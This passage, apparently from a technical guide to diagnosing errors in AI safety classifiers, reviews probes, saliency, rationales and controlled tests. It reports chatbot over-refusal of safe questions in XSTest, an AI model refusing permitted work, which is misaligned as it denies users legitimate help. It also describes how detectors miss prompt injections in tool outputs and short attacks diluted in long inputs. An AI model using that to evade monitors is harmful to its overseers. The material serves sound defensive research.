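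They compared the key tokens with keyword lists and other companies' classifiers, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. The remaining 3% included irrelevant symbols such as full stops, long passages that suggested the model had memorised the example, and fragments of disguised words.

The 97% is limited reassurance, because the check finds strange triggers but doesn't test whether the model uses ordinary ones sensibly. A crude classifier that flagged every text containing "kill" would also pass, since "kill" is on any list of unsafe words. People testing the model by hand found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. They also found that it overreacted to "black", as in "I hate black cats!"

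Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples, many built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was a group of people or an object. On real traffic, the average precision for hate, which measures how well the model ranks hateful texts above others, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. For graphic violence, it fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic then raised average precision to 0.843 for hate and 0.443 for graphic violence.

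Input reduction is less useful for false negatives. An empty message gets a low score, so almost any subset of the words in a missed threat will also score below the threshold. A team can instead look for words whose deletion pushes the score above the threshold, such as a phrase that presents the threat as fiction. It can also score every token in the vocabulary separately, which doesn't require a set of known errors.

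Key tokens can also be meaningless. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), a reading-comprehension model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers asked to choose between reduced texts and randomly shortened ones did so almost at random.

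Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The models had never been trained to be unsure about fragments, so their confidence stayed high after the meaning had gone. A leftover word may therefore show how the classifier treats a fragment but explain little about why it flagged the full message. The word is stronger evidence if it is left over in dozens of false positives and makes sense as a trigger.

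### Attention and saliency maps

Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much the representation of one word draws on each of the others. These weights can be shown as a coloured map, but researchers disagree about whether they explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test, so attention might still be informative. Even on their account, a team would have to test whether attention is informative in its own model before relying on it.

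Saliency maps estimate how much each word affects the classifier's score. Some methods delete the word and measure the change in score, while others use the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when the word's representation changes slightly. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that developers who want to know which words mattered should prefer saliency to attention, because saliency methods are designed for that purpose. This is sound advice, but saliency maps can be unstable. In one example from Feng's group, deleting the least important word from a question made "advertisement", previously the most important word, the least important.

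Researchers can check a saliency method by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which words the method should highlight. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) did this with text classifiers. Some of the most popular configurations of saliency methods gave poor results even for simple planted words, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. A safety team could run the same test on a copy of its own classifier before trusting any saliency map.

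Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models that relied on known artefacts and tested three kinds of explanation, including rankings of training examples. None worked well when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, like a blurred background. Saliency methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. In text, message length and lower-case typing are probably as hard to spot as a blurred background, because they are spread over the whole message and no single word would stand out on a saliency map.

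### Written rationales

Some guardrails write out their reasons, which are easier to read than a map. But a guardrail's verdict may not depend on the reason it gives, even if that reason is fluent. For example, the guardrail that Sadhu's group tested usually cited the right clause but rarely changed its verdict when the group reversed that clause.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined such reasons in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, a November study of guards that judge memes. They split each rationale into small factual statements about the image and had another model check each one against it. For rationales without visual errors, they then compared the stated reason for harm with the dataset's annotation of the target, type of harm or stance. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-8B-VL, with a plain prompt.

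| Memes about | Correct verdicts | Visual statements the image did not support | Correct "harmful" verdicts with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 65.0% | 27.5% | 14.3% |
| US politics | 58.3% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Misogyny | 71.8% | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| LGBTQ+ Pride | 66.3% | 25.4% | 45.1% |

The 45.1% may be too high because the prompt told the judging model to identify whom the meme targets, while the reference annotation for the Pride memes is the stance they express. This mismatch affects the other rows less, but roughly one in four to one in seven of their correct verdicts still had a wrong reason.

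On the Covid memes, a multi-step method called U-CoT+ made the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model more accurate but its descriptions of the images less reliable. Its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 72.6%, while the share of its visual statements that were supported fell from 69.1% to 59.1%. Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward for accurate visual statements. On the same memes, 94.5% of its statements were supported, compared with 71.4% for an earlier method, but its accuracy was slightly lower (78.0% against 78.9%). So a model's descriptions can become much more accurate without its verdicts improving.

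Text guardrails have a similar problem. *TRACE* (not the agent study of the same name discussed earlier) is a benchmark of prompts, reasoning and answers that compared guardrails' explanations with the passages that justified the labels. The guardrail with the best explanations had F1 scores of 84% to 88% for its verdicts but only 12% to 15% for its explanations' word overlap with those passages. The overlap scores probably understate the quality of the explanations, since a good paraphrase can share few words with the original.

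A rationale is most useful when it contains a mistake the team can check. One guard model mistook a bottle of bleach for cough drops in a meme that presented bleach as medicine, and classified the meme as harmless. The misidentification may have caused the error, and the team can test this by stating in the input what the bottle contains.

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

The "#" in OpenAI's model was a trace of where the training examples came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) investigated how much classifiers of malicious prompts depend on such traces. It combined 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), prompt injections and ordinary text. The main classifiers were linear probes on the activations at the end of the user's message.

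Standard cross-validation uses the same five-part rotation as confident learning and mixes the datasets, so the probe is trained on examples from every dataset it is tested on. Fomin also held out each dataset in turn, training a probe on the others and testing it on the one held out. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a prompt format, which resulted in 17 rounds.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
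|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe that identifies a prompt's source can often predict its label. This can't fully explain the lower accuracy on held-out datasets, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both.

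The pooled AUC may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because it compares scores from 17 probes that may not use the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. But differences in scale don't explain all of the loss, since the held-out AUC was only 0.655 within BIPIA, a set of documents with planted instructions.

The drop may have causes other than shortcuts. When Fomin removed both collections of direct harmful requests instead of one at a time, the probe's accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The probe needed examples of that kind, so missing coverage explains at least part of these errors.

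Released products show similar failures. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where the attacks are inside the output of an agent's tools. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged the harmless tool message "Password updated." with the maximum score of 1.00.

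PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, but the InjecAgent instructions appeared only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those included in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on the attack text gave no advantage when the surrounding format was different, so collecting more attack strings as short prompts would probably help very little.

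Holding out each dataset in turn takes little compute for a probe, which trains in minutes, but a lot for a large fine-tuned model. *Gate AI* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own detector on 16 benchmarks, includes this test and two other useful checks. The first is to train the detector on shuffled labels, after which it should perform no better than chance. The second is to measure whether the detector's scores simply follow the length of the text.

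### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to see what the probes had learned. This second network rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For Llama, it turned 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 47 were active at a time. Each feature is meant to stand for one concept, and people name it by reading the texts that activate it most.

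A linear probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and a feature's contribution to a verdict is its weight multiplied by its activation. In one jailbreak from the study, the user asks the model to play an AI from a world without restrictions and explain how to make "energetic materials". The two largest contributions came from features named "toxic roleplay" and "harmful AI responses", which fit the prompt well. The third came from "non-English/encoding", and "garbled characters" and "multilingual" were also in the top ten, although the prompt is in plain English. Either those names are wrong or the probe was right partly for odd reasons.

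Fomin's retention score measures whether a feature's weight depends on a single dataset:

retention of feature j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without dataset A, 2.1 without B and 0.3 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, and the smallest, 0.15, is the retention. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less, so this one qualifies, because most of its weight came from dataset C. If its activation in some prompt is 1.5, its ordinary contribution is 3.0. Multiplying by the retention reduces that to 0.45, which moves the feature down the list of reasons shown to a reviewer.

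Among the 50 features with the largest weights, the score flagged 14 on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff, and on Llama they range from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 features flagged on Llama were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have missed them.

A feature with low retention may still be relevant to harm. Six of the flagged features depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. Every Mosscap prompt has the same system message containing the word "LIGHTHOUSE", so the features may respond to that message. But the main data contain no other large set of password attacks, so a feature that detects requests for passwords would also lose its weight when Mosscap is removed. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the texts that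 activate the feature.

In another test, a classifier given the autoencoder features identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 5.6%. With the original activations, its accuracy was 89.1%. Information about the source is therefore available to a safety probe. But datasets also differ in topic and type of attack, which a good probe should use, so the 96.6% doesn't show how much the safety probe relies on other differences between them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly warns that linear probes for a concept can be highly accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

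### Why removing the shortcuts changed so little

If the 14 flagged features caused the poor results on new datasets, removing them should have improved those results. Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, and the average held-out AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. One dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. Removing the 22 flagged features on Gemma raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points.

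Fomin then removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the source dataset. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of email attacks, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Both datasets contain only attacks, so a general rise or fall in scores would have moved accuracy in the same direction on both. The removed directions must have carried information that lowered the probe's accuracy on LLMail and raised it on InjecAgent.

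The first removal probably has very little effect because the features are redundant. Suppose a classifier flags any message that scores above 1.0, and adds 0.6 each for an email header, a polite request and a mention of payment, which usually appeared together in attacks in its training data. A harmless invoice with all three scores 1.8. Removing one lowers the score to 1.2, so the classifier still flags the invoice.

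| Features present | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Header, request and payment | 1.8 | Flagged |
| Request and payment | 1.2 | Flagged |
| Header only | 0.6 | Passed |

The header is neither necessary nor sufficient for this classifier's error, although someone who inspects the classifier could reasonably call it a shortcut. The classifier still flags the invoice when the header is deleted, and it passes a message with only a header. Testing the other two features one at a time gives the same result, which a careless reader might take to mean that none of the three matters.

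The header is not a root cause as defined here, because changing it removes no errors. The better candidate is the training data, in which all three features accompany attacks. Adding harmless emails that contain all three would weaken the classifier's association between these features and attacks, whereas a filter for headers would address only one of them.

Fomin removed 14 features at once, but the retention score covered only the 50 features with the largest weights out of 131,072. Other features could easily carry the same information. Fomin is therefore right not to claim that the flagged shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment also doesn't show that shortcuts in general are harmless.

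Redundancy also makes the list of suspected features unstable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that when features are correlated, a method that selects only a few of them picks arbitrarily from each correlated group. Retraining on slightly different data could therefore produce a new list of "important" features even though the classifications barely change.

### Whether sparse autoencoders help

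Sparse autoencoder features have a mixed record as classifiers. On Llama 8B, the held-out AUC was 0.838 with the features and 0.912 with the original activations. On Gemma, the features did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the activations. Fomin also cites a comparison on 113 tasks in which probes on these features did worse in 98% of settings, and a 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that it was giving such research lower priority.

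For debugging, their value depends more on whether the features mean what their names suggest. There are good reasons for doubt:

- *Chance matches.* Searching thousands of features produces false alarms just as testing many slices does, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns. With 131,072 features and a 0.1% chance of a false match for each, about 131 would appear related to a classifier's errors even if none were. The paper proposes a statistical control on false discoveries.
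- *Mixed concepts.* In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), when two concepts tended to occur together, the autoencoder blended part of one into the feature for the other. Safety datasets in which attacks and email formatting go together invite exactly this.
- *Features that do not recur.* According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), good functional behaviour does not guarantee that an autoencoder's features are reproducible.

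The most relevant evidence comes from removing features and measuring the effect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a standard test. Researchers train a classifier on data in which, say, gender predicts profession. They then set a few gender-linked features to zero and measure how far the classifier's bias falls. The test shows whether those features control a known shortcut, but a team debugging a safety classifier usually doesn't know the shortcut in advance.

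Fomin's reweighted explanations haven't passed a test like that yet. Multiplying contributions by retention changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but the formula ranks low-retention features lower by design. Nobody has checked whether reviewers who see the new lists diagnose errors more accurately.

The features can still suggest causes that someone reading the errors would not think of. If "email formatting" contributes heavily to many false positives, the team can test whether the formatting is causing the errors by rewriting those messages so that only the formatting changes.

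## Testing a suspected cause with controlled inputs

Word deletion, saliency maps and autoencoder features suggest possible causes of an error. To test a suspected cause, a team writes pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected property and checks whether the classifier's verdict changes more often than it does after an unrelated edit of the same size. These tests take little work and can rule out a wrong explanation before anyone labels new data. Their main weakness is that an edit often changes more than its author intended.

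### From a suspicion to a test

A suspected cause must be specific enough to test, such as "The classifier flags harmless messages because they contain a word for killing or attacking" rather than "The classifier is confused by technical language." The test then takes five steps.

1. Define the property so that two people would agree on which texts have it.
2. Collect harmless messages that have the property, whether or not the classifier flagged them, and write a partner for each that lacks it. "How do I kill a frozen process?" becomes "How do I stop a frozen process?" The two form a minimal pair.
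3. Write down the prediction before running the classifier. If the word is responsible, many flagged messages should pass after the edit, and few should change the other way.
4. Make a control edit of equal size that leaves the suspected word alone, such as "How do I kill a stuck process?"
5. Run the classifier on all three versions at the usual threshold, and compare the target edit with the control edit.

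Removing the word from the flagged message shows whether the flag depends on it. Adding the word to harmless messages that the classifier does not flag shows whether it is enough to cause a flag. Both tests are worth running. If neither changes the classifier's output, the word may still be one of several overlapping features, like the email header in the invoice example, and the team should try changing several features together.

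### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a team collects 100 harmless messages that contain an alarming word. The classifier flags 52 of them, but only 28 after the team replaces the word.

| | Edited version flagged | Edited version passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| Original passed | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the 36 pairs in which the verdict changed. If the edit made flags neither more nor less likely, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so about 18 would go in each direction. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

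(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16

By chance alone, the value exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reaches 16 in fewer than 1 in 10,000. With fewer than about 25 changed pairs, calculating the exact probability is better, as for a series of coin tosses.

After the control edit, the classifier flags 48 of the 100 messages. The same test can compare the two edited versions of each message. The classifier flags 25 messages only in the control version and 5 only in the version without the alarming word. The result is (25 − 5)² / 30 = 13.3, and a value this large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The word does affect the verdict, but removing it prevents only about 20 more flags than the control edit does, and the classifier still flags 28 messages that no longer contain an alarming word. Most of the false positives therefore need another explanation.

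The control edit matters even more if the team starts from a list of known false positives. The classifier has flagged every original, so verdicts can change in only one direction. If a meaningless edit pushes 12 borderline messages below the threshold, McNemar's statistic is 12² / 12 = 12, which looks like strong evidence that the edit removed a cause. A control edit would push a similar number below the threshold, which would show that the 12 changes are not good evidence of a cause.

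### How much an unrelated edit can change

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that a test without a control can mislead. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. The model also changed 14.1% of its answers when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, so the first result does not by itself show gender bias.

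Larger edits also change more answers. The share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% when harmless paraphrases altered 5% of the text's tokens to 14% when they altered 60%. A one-word target edit therefore needs a one-word control. Yang's group then repeated a published study of how a patient's gender and writing style affect medical advice, this time with controls of matching size. The gender and style edits had a larger effect than the controls in only 5 of 120 tests. The other 115 results don't rule out an effect, because the study had just 100 cases and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would hide a real effect.

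Comparing scores can reveal effects that are too small to change the verdict. At most thresholds, for example, a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the verdict the same. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, tests based on the model's probabilities often detected moderate effects that counts of changed answers nearly always missed. A safety team can use scores to find out whether a property affects the classifier, then use verdicts to decide whether the effect is large enough to repair.

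It also helps to check that the test works by making changes whose effects are predictable. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed at least 87% of answers. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect. For a safety classifier, changing "kill a process" to "kill a neighbour" should raise the score sharply, and changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" should not.

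Even a one-word edit changes several properties of the input. "Stop" is less violent than "kill", but it is also more common and less technical. A team can also try "end" and "terminate" to see whether the result holds. Testing several substitutes is especially important for activation probes, because *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites with the same meaning strongly shifted a model's internal states, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

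### HateCheck and XSTest

Teams can sometimes use existing pairs instead of writing their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers. They listed 59 abilities such a classifier might need, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, leaving out those, such as judging humour, for which people disagree about the right label.

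Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences. The other 11 contain harmless sentences made by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". The researchers made most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Five annotators labelled each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages.

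The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers on five of the tests. One is a BERT model fine-tuned on tweets, and the other two are commercial products as they were in late 2020 and early 2021.

| Test | Correct label | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 82.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Hate in a negated sentence ("[group] lives do not matter") | Hateful | 85.0% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
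| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

BERT and Perspective handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so their errors in the last two rows can't be explained by a tendency to flag any offensive word. They made those errors on harmless sentences that contained a hateful phrase. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it passed nearly everything, and it caught only 2.9% of the hate in negated sentences. A test therefore needs both hateful and harmless examples for each contrast.

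Röttger and colleagues note that such tests give only indirect evidence of why a classifier fails. The training data may have gaps, or the model may be unable to represent the distinction. Comparing classifiers can help distinguish these causes. The study tested two BERT models with the same architecture, trained on different tweets. On sentences about disabled people, one model was 71.0% accurate and the other 37.1%, so the training data must account for much of that weakness. The researchers suggest training on similar sentences to repair it, but the repair would need its own test on new inputs.

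*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method. It contains safe questions that sound dangerous, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("kill a Python process"), some have a safe setting ("build a weapon in Minecraft"), and some ask for the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then made small edits to these questions to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, such as "kill a person".

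XSTest tests whether chatbots refuse too many safe questions. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, which XSTest attributes to oversensitivity to certain words. The results by question type suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Llama 2 refused 96% of questions made safe by their setting but 28% of those that used a word with two meanings, though both types contain alarming words. The two types used different words, so the comparison isn't controlled, and the researchers couldn't check their explanation against Llama 2's training data because it isn't public.

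Current guard models do much better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that its model, ARBITER, had a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest and missed 3.0% of the unsafe questions. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that ARBITER's successor, LR-Guard, had a false positive rate of 4.0% and missed 4.5% of the unsafe questions. The false positive rates correspond to 12 and 10 of the 250 safe questions, so the difference between them means little.

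On Aegis 2.0, another test set, the same two models flagged 38% and 40% of the prompts labelled safe. Versions trained on Aegis data flagged 13% and 16%, so part of the gap may come from the datasets defining "safe" differently. A good result on XSTest shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness on short English questions.

### What activation probes learned from two datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used controlled edits to investigate activation probes. They trained each probe on up to 500 harmful requests from one dataset and up to 500 ordinary requests from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets.

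The probes did far worse on new datasets, where they labelled most text harmless, whatever it asked for. After training on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and one of two harmful collections, they correctly labelled 79% to 95% of ordinary requests from Dolly, but caught only 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

The researchers then trained a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the datasets it was trained on was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. This result shows that the original test was too easy to reveal what the probes had learned. The researchers also take it as a sign that the probes rely on surface patterns, but two classifiers can both come close to 100% by using different information. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) similarly points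 out that in many public safety datasets the words alone reveal the label.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased these harmless requests. The table shows the probes' accuracy for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the ordinary dataset.

| Language model | Original | Harmful content replaced | Replaced, then paraphrased |
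|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Accuracy after replacement was between 8% and 37% across all the models and datasets tested. The researchers also tested the probes on the safe questions in XSTest and report false positive rates of 40% to 80%, but they don't break these down by model. They conclude that the probes had learned trigger words and "instructional patterns" (the phrasing and structure of the requests) rather than harmfulness.

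### How far the conclusion holds

The edited requests were harmless, so an accuracy of 20.6% means that the probe wrongly flagged 79.4% of them. The experiment therefore measured false positives, although Wang and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as a failure to recognise malicious input once the patterns are controlled. The result is still strong evidence that the probes responded to something that remained after the harmful content was removed.

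The cause is less clear. It may have been sentence structure, but the instructions to GPT-4o also called for replacements that sounded or looked like the original word, such as "book" for "bomb". The edited requests therefore kept some of the original spelling, and some of them may have read strangely. One suggested replacement for "launder money" was "lauder clothes". Anyone repeating the experiment should have people check that the edited requests are harmless and make sense.

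A more serious problem is that paraphrasing with a language model can change the opening phrase, word order, length, vocabulary and tone all at once. Any of these changes could have caused the recovery in accuracy, as could the text no longer resembling AdvBench. Similar probes had already labelled most harmful requests from new datasets harmless. If paraphrasing makes a request unfamiliar, the probe may label it harmless for the same reason, and 96% accuracy would not mean that it had detected harmless content.

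Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would have tested this. If the probe still flagged the paraphrases, it could detect harm in the new wording. If it classified them as harmless too, paraphrasing had pushed all the requests towards "harmless". Wang's group paraphrased only the harmless versions, so their results fit both explanations.

The training data also limit how widely the conclusion applies. With one harmful dataset and one ordinary dataset, any consistent difference between the two predicts the label perfectly. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) acknowledges that its own probe, trained to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, may have relied on their source, topic or phrasing. Wang's group got similar results with other layers, other types of probe and models without safety training. They conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but a simpler explanation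 is that all these probes learned from the same two datasets.

Fomin's results on held-out datasets showed that probes trained on more varied data do better. Wu and Wei trained probes on up to a million factual statements in minimal pairs, where the true and false versions differed only in the answer. With the largest model, the AUC was about 0.94. This result shows that probes can learn more than the style of a dataset, although classifying truth is a different task from classifying harm.

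The language models that Wang's group probed could also recognise harm when asked directly, correctly labelling at least 96.5% of the requests in each of two harmful datasets and two ordinary ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses this ability by asking the model to classify the input before the probe reads its activations. This made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, even when the categories were called only "A" and "B", so attack-related words in the instruction can't explain the gain.

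### Separating format from vocabulary

A team can find out whether a classifier reacts to format or vocabulary by varying the two independently. The team writes four versions of each harmless request, using fixed templates rather than a language model's paraphrases so that nothing else changes. The false positive rates below are invented.

| Format | Neutral word ("stop a frozen process") | Alarming word ("kill a frozen process") |
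|---|---|---|
| "How do I …?" | 4% | 10% |
| "Write a step-by-step tutorial on how to …" | 20% | 60% |

The alarming word alone adds 6 points and the tutorial format alone adds 16. Together they add 56 points, rather than the roughly 22 expected if the two effects were independent. The word matters mainly in a format common in attacks. A team that tested the word only in ordinary questions would have found a 6-point difference and might have dismissed it. XSTest could lead to the same mistake, because all its prompts are questions.

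The team should also write harmful requests in the same four versions. A classifier that catches "poison a neighbour" in a tutorial request but misses it in an ordinary question also relies on format for its correct verdicts, so a repair that only weakened this reliance could make it miss more harmful requests. Each format needs several templates, because the wording of any single template could affect the results. The team can use McNemar's test to compare any two versions of the same requests, provided it chooses the comparisons in advance.

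Wu and Wei used a related design to build training data. They had Claude rewrite harmful requests from 31 public datasets and write a harmless version of each that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, one harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and the harmless version asks about "stage money notes". For the jailbreak data, they put both requests in a pair into the same wrapper, chosen from 261, so that a classifier could not predict the label from the wrapper. When a word kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, they had it included in the other kind in later pairs.

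Even carefully matched pairs can contain wording differences that reveal the label, as Schwarz's did. To check for this, a team can train a word-count classifier on some of its pairs and test it on the rest. If that classifier does much better than chance, the words alone help predict the label, and the pairs can't show whether the safety classifier has learned anything beyond word choice.

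## Choosing a repair that fits the cause

Once a test supports a suspected cause, the team can choose a repair. The table lists each cause with its usual repair and an observation that would show the diagnosis was wrong. Some of the seven causes listed at the start are split into separate rows because different forms of them need different repairs.

| Cause | Repair | Observation that would show the diagnosis was wrong |
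|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Correct the labels and retrain | Blind relabelling confirms the old labels |
| Unclear policy | Rewrite the rule, then relabel the examples it affects | Annotators already agree about the inputs that the classifier gets wrong |
| Classifier made for a different policy | Use a classifier made for the operator's own policy | The verdicts are also wrong under the classifier's original policy |
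| Missing coverage | Add examples of the missing kind | The training set already has plenty of correctly labelled examples of that kind |
| Shortcut | Add examples in which the feature appears with the opposite label | Changing the feature, alone or with others that accompany it, changes the verdict no more often than a control edit |
| Missing information | Add the information to the input | People who receive only the classifier's input label it correctly |
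| Too little model capacity | Train a larger classifier | A larger classifier trained on the same data makes the same errors |
| Unsuitable architecture | Change how the classifier combines what it receives | The errors are just as common on inputs where the design should make no difference |
| Bad threshold | Reset it on labelled examples from current traffic | Harmful and harmless scores overlap so much that no threshold gives acceptable error rates |
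| Pipeline fault | Repair the faulty component | The classifier makes the same errors when someone runs it by hand on the correct input |

Most of these observations take far less work than the repair. Only missing coverage and shortcuts require new training examples as the first step, and those examples must be of a particular kind, such as harmless texts that contain trigger words. Published cases of the other causes show how the repairs work in practice, although few of the teams changed one thing at a time.

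### Averages that hide a short attack

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini missed attacks in long inputs because of how they combined token scores. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one number. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes without long inputs and tested them on very long ones, which they made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

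The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Suppose that harmless tokens score −1, harmful tokens score 4, and the probe flags an input if the average is above 0. A harmful request of 200 tokens has an average of 4 on its own. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average becomes:

(200 × 4 − 899,800 × 1) / 900,000 = −0.999

An input with no harmful tokens averages −1. Ordinary variation between inputs would be much larger than a difference of 0.001, so no threshold could reliably separate the two.

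An attention probe calculates a weighted average, with weights that it learns, so suspicious tokens can count for more. This helps less than one might expect. Even if each harmful token counted 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the average would still be below the threshold:

(200,000 × 4 − 899,800 × 1) / 1,099,800 = −0.09

A probe that takes the maximum instead gives this request a score of 4 however long the input is. But a long input contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by accident. If that happens to one harmless token in a million, independently of the others, the probe will wrongly flag 0.1% of inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of inputs with 900,000.

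Rolling windows are a compromise in which the probe averages the scores within each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. One stray token with a score of 4 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.5, which is too low to trigger a flag. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 4 still average 4. The probes that Kramár's group built also weight the tokens within each window.

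| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Maxima (version with the most false positives) | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% |
| Rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
| Attention, with long inputs in the training data | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |

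Three probes that used maxima caught all the long attacks, but they flagged between 6.53% and 82.14% of the harmless long inputs. How the researchers trained a probe therefore mattered as well as how it combined the scores. Training more copies of the same design would have reduced errors much less than choosing a better design. Across designs, picking the best of 100 copies on validation data typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.003 compared with a middling copy. Moving from the average design to the best one lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

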